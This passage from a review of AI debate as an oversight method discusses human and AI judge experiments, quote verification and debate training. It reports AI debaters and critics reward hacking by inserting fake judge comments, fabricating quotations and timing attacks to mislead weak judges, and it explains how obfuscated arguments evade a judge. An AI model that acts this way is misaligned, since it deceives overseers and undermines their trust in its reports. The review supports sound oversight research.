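Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors. In a slightly adapted version, Alice claims that the number is prime. She takes the range in which its smallest factor would have to lie, splits it at a point that makes the factor equally likely to be on either side, and says that neither part contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he cannot tell which without making progress toward factoring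 the number, which is far too hard. If he guesses, Alice splits the part he chose and he has to guess again. After 20 splits, the chance that he has guessed right every time is about one in a million. If any guess was wrong, the judge examines a range that contains no factor, and Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate. Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so Alice should be able to find a mistake in his test if there is one. They worry more about arguments in ordinary language, where the dishonest side is harder to recognise.

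A dishonest debater can build an argument by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim with others chosen in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough false things to prove almost anything.

Suppose Alice argues that the melting ice raises the water level, using 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who examines one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and would have to examine 950 steps to have a 95% chance. Bob can insist that there is an error somewhere, but Alice can say the same about a long, sound argument that Bob makes. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who says it must be wrong but cannot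 say where.

Honest arguments about the puzzles were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two of these arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. Even where the debaters disagreed most about a final step, one was nearly certain of it and the other was 96% sure, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano say that someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws in such arguments, so it is unclear how often a skilled opponent would find them.

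This tactic depends on claims that neither debater can settle, so it is harder to use when the debate is about a short certified text. If Alice says that the captain in a story was in debt, Bob can search the whole story for evidence and challenge her to quote some. Most arguments about a story also need only a few steps, and Bob can check them all. In the discussion below *Debate update*, one reader proposed something similar for debates without a source text. Each debater would write out a complete argument in advance, and the other could quote from it to expose a gap or a contradiction. Another participant agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

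Length therefore matters as well as certification. An error could be as hard to find in a certified archive of a million pages, or in a long chain of reasoning from a short text, as in a long physics argument.

### Debates about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues tested human judges more systematically in 2026. They recruited about 690 people online for five conditions and kept 507 responses after excluding some people, such as those who failed an attention check. One group questioned a consultant. A second read a debate and answered the question it was about, while a third read a debate and answered a different question on the same topic. A fourth read a debate and discussed it with other people, and a fifth read a debate and discussed it with two AI models.

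The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the 3D printing of human organs. For each development, the researchers wrote one pair of general statements and ten pairs of more specific ones, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One general pair is about whether people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. A related specific pair is about what the United States did in the 1970s. The true statement is that it banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

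Participants first said which general statement they believed. The researchers used these answers to keep the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal, removing some responses at random where one side was too large. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read three rounds of argument and chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote up to 100 words per turn and had no hidden document to quote.

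The dishonest debater had to argue as if the false general statement were true. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater cited Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. Its opponent said that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic airliner and that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. Judges could check this only against what they already knew. Khan and colleagues expected the quote tool to prevent this kind of invented history.

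The table shows the results for the two main groups. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched to the right answer | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58.2; 67.9 | 57.4; 73.4 |

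The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = .028, adjusted for the number of tests), but the small decline after consultancy is not. Consultancy raised judges' confidence more than debate did, although it did not improve their accuracy.

A significant change in one group and no significant change in another do not prove that the groups differ. Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, but their figures allow a rough one. The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.75%, are not significantly different (p ≈ 0.25). The changes in accuracy, a rise of 16.3 points and a fall of 2.5, differ more clearly (p ≈ 0.03, unadjusted for multiple tests).

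The second comparison may overstate debate's advantage, because the debate group started 10 points lower, and a group that starts low by chance tends to rise anyway. In the two groups who later discussed their debates, reading the debates raised scores from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3% before any discussion, but neither gain was significant. There is therefore reasonable evidence that debate helped people, but only weak evidence that it helped more than consultancy.

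Much of the gain came from people who started with the false general belief. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among those who started with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

People who answered a different question after the debate were right 58.4% of the time, which is close to the result for the original question. This suggests that some of them had learned something about the topic as a whole, but the figure is not significantly better than chance.

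An overseer could get more accurate answers from such judges by combining their votes. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if more confident judges had more weight. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence kept rising.

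Judges' confidence was still informative after they had read a debate. Those who put it at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time. An overseer could act only on these verdicts, but would then leave more questions unanswered.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved, as described earlier, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of a statistically significant decline. Most of the larger models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate than people did.

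Some of the smaller models seem to have barely weighed the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Carro and colleagues also told some judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then often pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate whichever belief it was given.

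### What explains the gap between 57.6% and 88%?

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' story debates were about 30 points more accurate than those in Carro and colleagues' main debate group. The experiments differ in many ways besides verified quotes, so the quotes may not fully explain the gap.

| | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Events in an unseen story | Real science and technology |
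| Choice of questions | Careful readers agreed on the answer | The researchers wrote the statements, and no expert checked them |
| Judges' beliefs beforehand | Almost none | About half held a related false belief |
| Judges' practice | Enough to describe their judging habits in a survey | One debate each |
| Debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, with the most persuasive of 16 drafts | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Length of each argument | Up to 150 words | Up to 100 words |
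| Verified quotes | Yes | No |

Part of the gap between the two experiments existed before anyone read a debate. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time on their own, although on a separate set of questions, while Carro and colleagues' debate group was right 41.3% of the time before the debate. From those starting points, debate added 28 points in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 16 in Carro and colleagues'.

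Khan and colleagues' judges were right after 78% of consultancies and Carro and colleagues' after 48.75%, a difference of 29 points. The gap between the studies is almost the same for debate, so its cause probably isn't specific to debate. Verified quotes could explain it, because Khan and colleagues' consultants had them too, but so could easier questions, more practised judges and the absence of false beliefs.

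The false statements in Carro and colleagues' experiment were also harder to reject than most. The researchers wrote each one to follow from a general belief that many participants held, and matched it to the true statement in length and detail. But the dishonest debater had to deny that a whole technology existed, which may have sounded absurd to anyone who had heard of Concorde. A debater who could choose a subtler lie might have done better.

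Experimenters could isolate the effect of quotes by running the same debates twice, with the same debaters and with judges who hold the same beliefs, and letting the debaters show certified extracts from reference works in only one version. Suitable extracts should exist, because many of the true statements came from reliable sources such as NASA's web pages.

### Sources on both sides

Real debaters will often have sources to cite, even if nobody verifies them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this situation with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The claims came from a dataset whose makers had checked them against scientific articles. Of the 68 judges, half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics, who believed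 that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The researchers searched the web for articles on each claim to give to the debaters, two copies of GPT-4o. They looked for reliable sources that supported the truth and for misinformation that supported the false version, sometimes searching unreliable sites to find it. Debaters could cite either kind with a link, but judges could not consult the sources.

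These citations were much weaker evidence than verified quotes. Rahman and colleagues do not describe any tool that compared a citation with its source. They also used GPT-4o to expand short search results into longer texts, so a debater could copy its material exactly and still not be quoting the original page. Even a perfect check would only have confirmed that a misleading article said what the debater claimed. In the earlier calculation, the text contained a strong quote for the false answer with probability q, but here the researchers supplied such material on purpose.

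Judges' accuracy still rose, from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. With a consultant, who was wrong half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The 10-point difference in final accuracy was significant overall. It was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, where it was not significant.

The comparison favours debate in one respect, because the debate judges were more practised and perhaps better at weighing arguments. All 68 judges took part in the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, though their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher. The selection matters less for the 6.9-point gain within the debate group, but less careful judges might not have gained as much.

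The consultancy results show how vulnerable a judge is when one side controls uncertified evidence. Based on the published breakdown, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it did not. Dishonest consultants therefore misled them in 63% of cases, compared with 40% in Michael and colleagues' story experiment. The quote tool may account for some of that difference, but the COVID-19 consultants were AI models while the story consultants were people, and many of the COVID-19 judges already agreed with the false answer.

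Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the average from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after consultancy judges would have scored better by always saying 50%.

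These results count against the strongest version of the critics' objection, that debate helps people only when someone certifies the evidence. But the gains are much smaller than in the story experiments, and Rahman and colleagues' judges may have recognised some of the better sources by name.

### When judges look things up themselves

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people check long answers written by GPT-4 by searching the web. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. In both groups, people became more confident in its answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

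One possible explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who expects an answer to be right may search for pages that support it and skim past the others, and the web has pages supporting many wrong answers. Judges in the story experiments did not face this problem because there was only one source, and it was always right about the story.

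The participants in this study had no opponent to point out contrary evidence, so the study does not show how debate would work with web access. Recchia and colleagues came closer to debate in another study, in which 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly by itself. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, without rebuttals. This brought no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Similarly, debate helped Kenton and colleagues' AI judges notice the stronger model's mistakes without making them more accurate overall.

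Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Some of that success probably came from people who had knowledge the chatbot lacked. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, so participants may have done well mainly by giving the answers they knew and otherwise accepting the chatbot's. Carro and colleagues' judges may have similarly relied on their own knowledge when they rejected a history without Concorde. This check will become less useful as models' knowledge surpasses that of their judges.

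## Does making debaters more persuasive still favour the truth without a source?

The accuracy figures from the story experiments apply to particular debaters, most of which newer models have since surpassed. Developers who used debate would keep training models to win as the models improved. For future systems, these figures therefore matter less than how the judge's accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. A judge who is right 76% of the time today may do better with the next model if persuasive skill mainly helps the honest side, and worse if it mainly helps the dishonest side.

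Developers can measure a debater's persuasiveness by counting how often the judge sides with it. This does not require knowing the right answer, so they can train debaters to be persuasive even on questions that no person can answer. But this training rewards telling the truth only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

### Stronger debaters in the story experiments

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models. Some debaters used the most persuasive of up to 32 drafts, while others revised a draft after reading a critique. Each debater faced four opponents and argued both sides of every question, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

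The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

When each model chose from 16 drafts, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo −60. With this 201-point difference, GPT-4-Turbo should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)), or about 76%, of their debates.

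Each debater also received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Its correct-answer advantage is the first rating minus the second. If a model with an advantage of 201 points debates a copy of itself, the same formula gives the copy defending the right answer a 76% chance of winning, which is also the judge's expected accuracy. If the model gained 100 points on both ratings, it would be much more persuasive, but the judge's expected accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy rises only if the model improves more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

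In the story debates, models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when defending the correct answer. On a separate set of questions, where each debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate when the debaters were higher rated. The pattern held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, even though the drafts had not been selected to persuade those judges.

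In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants chose from more drafts, and consultants defending wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The judge may also have agreed too readily. It sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, and a judge who always agrees with a consultant is right only half the time.

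The debate trend also warrants some caution. It is less clear among the strongest debaters, and it was weaker when a model other than the judge selected the drafts. Khan and colleagues also had people judge two weaker debaters, with ratings of 79 and −60. People were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend would predict, but the two produced very similar results despite the large gap between their ratings. The ratings came from model judges, which may be persuaded by different things than people are.

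### Better arguments or better quotes?

Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, so skill at quoting may explain part of the trend. The earlier calculation with p and q, the chances that the text contains a strong quote for the right and the wrong answer, shows why such skill would help the honest side. Suppose that a debater finds a strong quote, if there is one, with probability s. The judge's accuracy is then

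½ + s(p − q)/2.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, accuracy rises from 60% when s = 0.5 to 70% when s = 1. Both debaters improve equally at searching, but the honest one benefits more because the text contains more evidence for the right answer. With the company files that favoured the wrong answer (p = 0.5 and q = 0.9), the same improvement lowers accuracy from 40% to 30%. More skilful debaters can therefore make the judge more or less accurate, depending on the evidence available to them.

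Khan and colleagues removed quotes only for their strongest debater, so their test cannot show whether the trend depends on quoting. Running the whole tournament without the quote tool would test this directly.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to win story debates rather than only choosing among its drafts. Radhakrishnan had tried this earlier without significantly improving judges' accuracy. The new debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side scored higher, regardless of which answer was right, and training made the model more likely to write speeches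 like it.

Before this training, the model won 31% of its debates against versions of itself from different stages of the process. Afterwards it won 67%, and the judge's accuracy had risen by 4 percentage points. The gain in accuracy is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but their judges did not become more accurate.

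After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words and the consultant's contained 70% fewer, although the consultant's change was barely statistically significant. One would expect this if better quoting improved the judge's accuracy, but training may also have changed the arguments in other ways.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy. The table shows the judge's average accuracy across the stages of training.

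| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant disappeared when the judge could compare arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, even though neither had seen the other's argument. Judges were also about as accurate after one-round debates, which had no rebuttals, as after two-round debates.

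But judges who read two consultants side by side did not become more accurate as the consultants trained, so having an opponent may have mattered mainly during training. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so debaters gain less from repeating claims or asserting them without evidence. Consistent with this, debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o, while consultants' success carried over much less reliably.

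This explanation assumes that one side can offer support the judge trusts, such as verified quotes in a debate about a story. Arnesen and colleagues share the critics' doubt that hiding a text from the judge is a good stand-in for gaps in reasoning ability.

### A weaker trend on other questions

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters on tasks with and without a hidden article. The debaters ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing from four drafts, and they wrote only opening arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main judge.

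Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this was especially clear on the tasks without an article. Truth can therefore have an advantage even when nobody can quote a hidden text. But that advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. It grew slightly on the tasks with an article, where stronger debaters also made the judge more accurate. The debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less on the tasks without an article.

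The result may be flat because persuasive skill doesn't favour the truth on these questions, or because the judge relied mostly on its own knowledge, so the debaters' skill made little difference. Five debaters are also too few to reveal a modest trend, and they could not reply to each other.

Choosing from four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mildly bad sign for training, because choosing persuasive drafts approximates training a model to persuade but takes less compute.

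### Training on mathematics

A later Google DeepMind experiment tested the effect of training directly, without a hidden text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If it accepted the answer in six of the votes, for example, the proposer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout training.

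For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer on the judge's votes with no critic. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's ratings replace human ones. It led to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. The proposer's score kept rising, but the share of problems it solved peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

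When trained with a critic, the proposer did not develop this trick, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The table shows the highest share of new problems the proposer solved under each kind of training.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

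Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on true answers. The gain is only 2 points, and the researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training. Slower learning may partly explain why accuracy held steady, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions.

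In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training still brought its accuracy close to the usual peak. The researchers suspect the model abandoned the instruction because it could win more easily by solving a problem correctly than by defending an error. On these problems, rewarding persuasion favoured the truth, at least for the proposer.

### When critics learn to mislead

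In early trials without a word limit, the critic came to write much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to penalise critiques that exceeded a limit, set at between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this one. But a short limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

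Even with a limit, the critics' instructions had little lasting effect. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both kinds found fault with almost everything. They pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems.

The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. A quote tool could have exposed the made-up quotations by checking them against the problem and the solution.

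Letting the proposer reply to the critic also helped. With a reply, the proposer trained by the weakened judge solved nearly as many problems as the one trained by the normal judge without a reply. This is better evidence for rebuttals than the story experiments, though the replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations.

A further test compared a critic's ability to recognise the truth with its ability to show it to a weaker judge. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when the researchers trained it to judge them using the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict. A verified quote makes it easier to convince the judge.

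In a smaller experiment from 2026, training the debaters made the judge's verdicts worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B to play proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer solved more problems as training went on, and did better than one trained without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply.

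A proposer can improve even while the judge gets worse, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge still rejects most correct solutions, but they get a higher average reward than wrong ones, so the proposer learns to write more of them. That may be good enough for a developer who wants a better problem-solver, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to act on the judge's verdicts.

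The word limit and the better judge may explain more of the difference between the two experiments than the rules the researchers blame. Under those rules, the critic always gained from a rejection and had the last word. But the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had both advantages too, and the judge there stayed reliable for much longer. When Qwen3-30B itself judged the debates in the smaller experiment, the decline was slower and milder. Kenton and colleagues also note that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its easier problems before training. The published comparison has only one training run per condition, so chance may also have affected it.

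### Does the critic have to improve?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by choosing among drafts. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The questions covered programming, grid puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer or the critic picked several drafts at random and kept the one most likely to win. With ten picks, the highest-scoring of the 50 solutions has about an 18% chance of being kept, compared with 2% for a single pick.

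When the proposer chose its solutions using the judge's score alone, its programs became more convincing but were correct less often. Adding an ordinary critic removed this problem. Making the critic more persuasive, by having it choose its most damaging critiques, had almost no further effect on accuracy for any of the three kinds of question.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because a proposer that chooses among 50 drafts can change only to a limited extent, while one that trains for many steps may learn to get past a critic that never adapts. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method may put too little pressure on the proposer for the value of a better critic to show, and that 28 questions are too few for broad conclusions.

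A better critic did help on some programming questions, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. One program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. In the critic's test case, the walker starts at a central point joined to two outer points and moves to a random neighbour at each step. The program's formula gives 6 steps. The critic said the right answer was 4, and the judge then put the chance that the program was correct at 0%, compared with 59% after a weaker critique.

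The critic was right that the program was wrong, but its own calculation was wrong too, although Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The right answer is 5. The walker takes one step to an outer point and one step back. If it then needs E more steps on average to reach the other outer point, E = 1 + ½(1 + E), so E = 3. The judge had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so it had little chance to notice the critic's mistake. The same mistake could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

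### What a judge cannot work out

A more careful judge could have caught that mistake with a few lines of arithmetic. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could check steps in the same way, and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. So the mathematics results, like the earlier successes with code and logic, do not show what happens when a judge cannot make such checks.

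Suppose two debaters disagree about why a city's new bus service has attracted few passengers, and the judge has no survey or ticket records. Training might teach both debaters to tell more plausible stories, but the mathematics results do not show which debater would gain more. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model judge may be much worse at telling persuasive falsehoods from sound reasoning on questions like this.

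## What would have to hold for quote-based results to carry over?

If the city had ticket records, the dispute about its bus service would be more like a debate about a story, because both sides could quote figures that the judge trusts. But even with genuine records, the judge could reach the wrong verdict. The story experiments met several conditions, and a real dispute might meet only some of them.

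### Six conditions

Debaters must be able to cite the facts that decide the question. In the stories, a few short passages were usually enough to decide it. In other settings, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, some of an AI system's reasons may be impossible to put into words.

The evidence debaters can cite must also favour the truth. In the earlier calculation, this meant that a strong quote for the right answer had to be more likely than one for the wrong answer (p > q). Rahman and colleagues weakened this condition by giving the dishonest debater misinformation to cite, and debate then raised accuracy by only 7 points.

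Someone has to be able to check the evidence reliably, and with little enough effort to do it whenever it matters. A quote tool meets both conditions. But in the experiment with fictional continents, a few checks by a fallible model made judges less accurate than no checks.

A judge who can see every fact still has to reason from the facts to the answer. The Google DeepMind paper mentions a 2019 suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. It also mentions a 2024 experiment in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code, with mostly negative results.

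Experts can struggle with this step too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether a new AI system is scheming. They expect experts to still disagree about some parts of a hard research question after an oversight method breaks it up. Breaking up the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they do not know how far that is true of AI alignment research.

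The opponent has to find whatever the other side left out. In the story experiments, honest debaters often missed a useful passage even though the text was short enough to read in one sitting. With code and puzzles, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends testing for this advantage before relying on debate.

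Finally, debate has to beat both consultancy and the judge working alone. Even that may not be enough, because Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time on school arithmetic. A judge who simply believed it would look very accurate while providing no oversight. A harder baseline for a story experiment would let the judge working alone search the text and read as many words as the debaters quoted.

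Small failures add up. As an invented example, suppose that five conditions each hold in 90% of disputes, independently: the facts are cited, the evidence is favourable, it is checked, the reasoning from it is sound, and omissions are found. All five hold in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of disputes. A judge who is right in those and guesses in the rest has an accuracy of about 80%. If each condition holds in 80% of disputes, accuracy falls to 66%.

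### A dispute about a paper's data

Suppose a paper reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 200 pupils to a tutoring programme and 200 to a comparison group. The 140 pupils who finished the programme averaged 70 marks in the final exam, and the comparison group averaged 64. The paper concludes that tutoring raised marks by 6 points.

The other 60 pupils dropped out of the programme but still sat the exam, and averaged 50. The average for everyone assigned to tutoring is therefore

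(140 × 70 + 60 × 50) / 200 = 64,

the same as in the comparison group. Alice argues that the data support the paper's conclusion, and Bob argues that they don't.

Both debaters can cite what they need if the published data file covers all 400 pupils. If the researchers deleted the dropouts' marks, Bob can show that 60 pupils are missing but not what marks those pupils got.

Whether the evidence favours the truth depends on which sources the quote tool covers. The paper's text probably favours Alice, because the researchers wrote it to support their conclusion, but the data file favours Bob. A tool that certified quotes only from the text could therefore help the wrong side.

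A program can confirm the marks in the file and recalculate both averages almost instantly. It cannot check whether the teachers marked the exams fairly, but neither debater disputes the marking.

The judge then has to understand why the dropouts matter. Bob can explain that struggling pupils may have been more likely to drop out, so excluding them would make tutoring look better than it was. Most adults could follow this. But Alice may reply that the dropouts attended too few sessions to benefit, and that tutoring works for those who finish. Bob should answer that nobody knows which pupils in the comparison group would have finished the tutoring, so the 140 who did finish can't be fairly compared with that group. A judge without statistical training may not know who is right.

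Bob can find the omission by comparing the number of pupils who enrolled with the number in the paper's analysis. An omission would be much harder for him to find if the researchers had tried 40 different exams and kept no record of the 39 that showed no benefit.

With a complete data file, the facts are citable, favourable, easy to check and easy to find. It is less certain that debate would improve the judge's reasoning. Nobody has shown that it would beat a judge working alone with the file, and a trained judge might ask about dropouts without prompting. Researchers could test this on published papers whose errors were discovered later. If Alice and Bob argued instead about whether tutoring would work in other schools, the file would not contain the facts needed to settle the question.

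### Switching the quote tool on and off

The most direct test of the critics' objection would run debates and consultancies on the same questions, with the quote tool on for half of them. Khan and colleagues' quotes-only and arguments-only tests came close, but removing the quotes removed both the evidence and the check that it was genuine. Kenton and colleagues used two versions of the same science questions, but the versions also differed in how much the debaters knew.

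A better experiment would let debaters read and quote the story in both conditions and change only whether a program certifies the quotes. If researchers delete the "verified" marks from finished transcripts, the quotes are still genuine, so the experiment measures only how much judges rely on the marks. If debaters instead write new arguments knowing that nobody will check their quotes, the experiment also includes the lies that the tool had deterred.

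Current models may not take that opportunity. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that experiments like theirs depend on models acting out dishonesty reasonably well when told to. The researchers would need to tell the dishonest debater that it may invent passages, or train it to win without the tool. Otherwise the quote tool could look unnecessary only because the debater hadn't tried to invent any.

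The table shows invented results for such an experiment.

| | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote tool on | 86% | 76% | 10 points |
| Quote tool off | 78% | 76% | 2 points |

Verification accounts for 8 of the 10 points here. To detect this effect, the researchers have to compare two differences, each of which is itself uncertain. If accuracy is near 80% and the judgments are independent, the standard error of the comparison with n judgments in each of the four conditions is

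√(4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.8/√n.

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. So

n = (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.08)² = 28² = 784,

or about 780 judgments in each condition and more than 3,100 in total. Detecting debate's 10-point lead with the tool on would take only about 250 judgments in each of two conditions.

Michael and colleagues collected 250 judgments. Splitting them equally among the four conditions would have put about 62 in each, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 28 points or larger. Carro and colleagues' 507 usable responses would also be too few.

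The calculation assumes independent judgments. Carro and colleagues came close to this by showing each person only one debate, but practised judges usually give many verdicts. If each judge gives ten, and verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the number of verdicts needed rises by 45%, to about 1,140 in each condition. AI judges could supply thousands of verdicts cheaply, but verdicts from one model would share its weaknesses and might not resemble people's.

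An 8-point effect would support the critics, because most of debate's lead over consultancy would depend on verified quotes. But with 780 judgments in each condition, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 14 points. If debate led by 10 points with or without the tool, the defenders could argue that having an opponent matters more than having verified quotes. The interval would then run from about −6 to 6 points, so verification might still account for half the lead.

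The quote tool could also help both formats equally. Suppose that removing it lowered judges' accuracy from 86% to 76% in debate and from 76% to 66% in consultancy. Debate would keep its 10-point lead, but its 86% accuracy would not carry over. To test whether debate still helped at all, the researchers would also need a group of judges who answered alone. If that group scored 78%, judges would do worse with a debate that lacked the tool than with no debate.

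Defenders could accept an 8-point effect and still say it does not matter, because real overseers will have evidence to check. The experiment would measure how much debate depends on verification, but not how often real overseers will be able to verify claims or how well.

### Making the evidence worse

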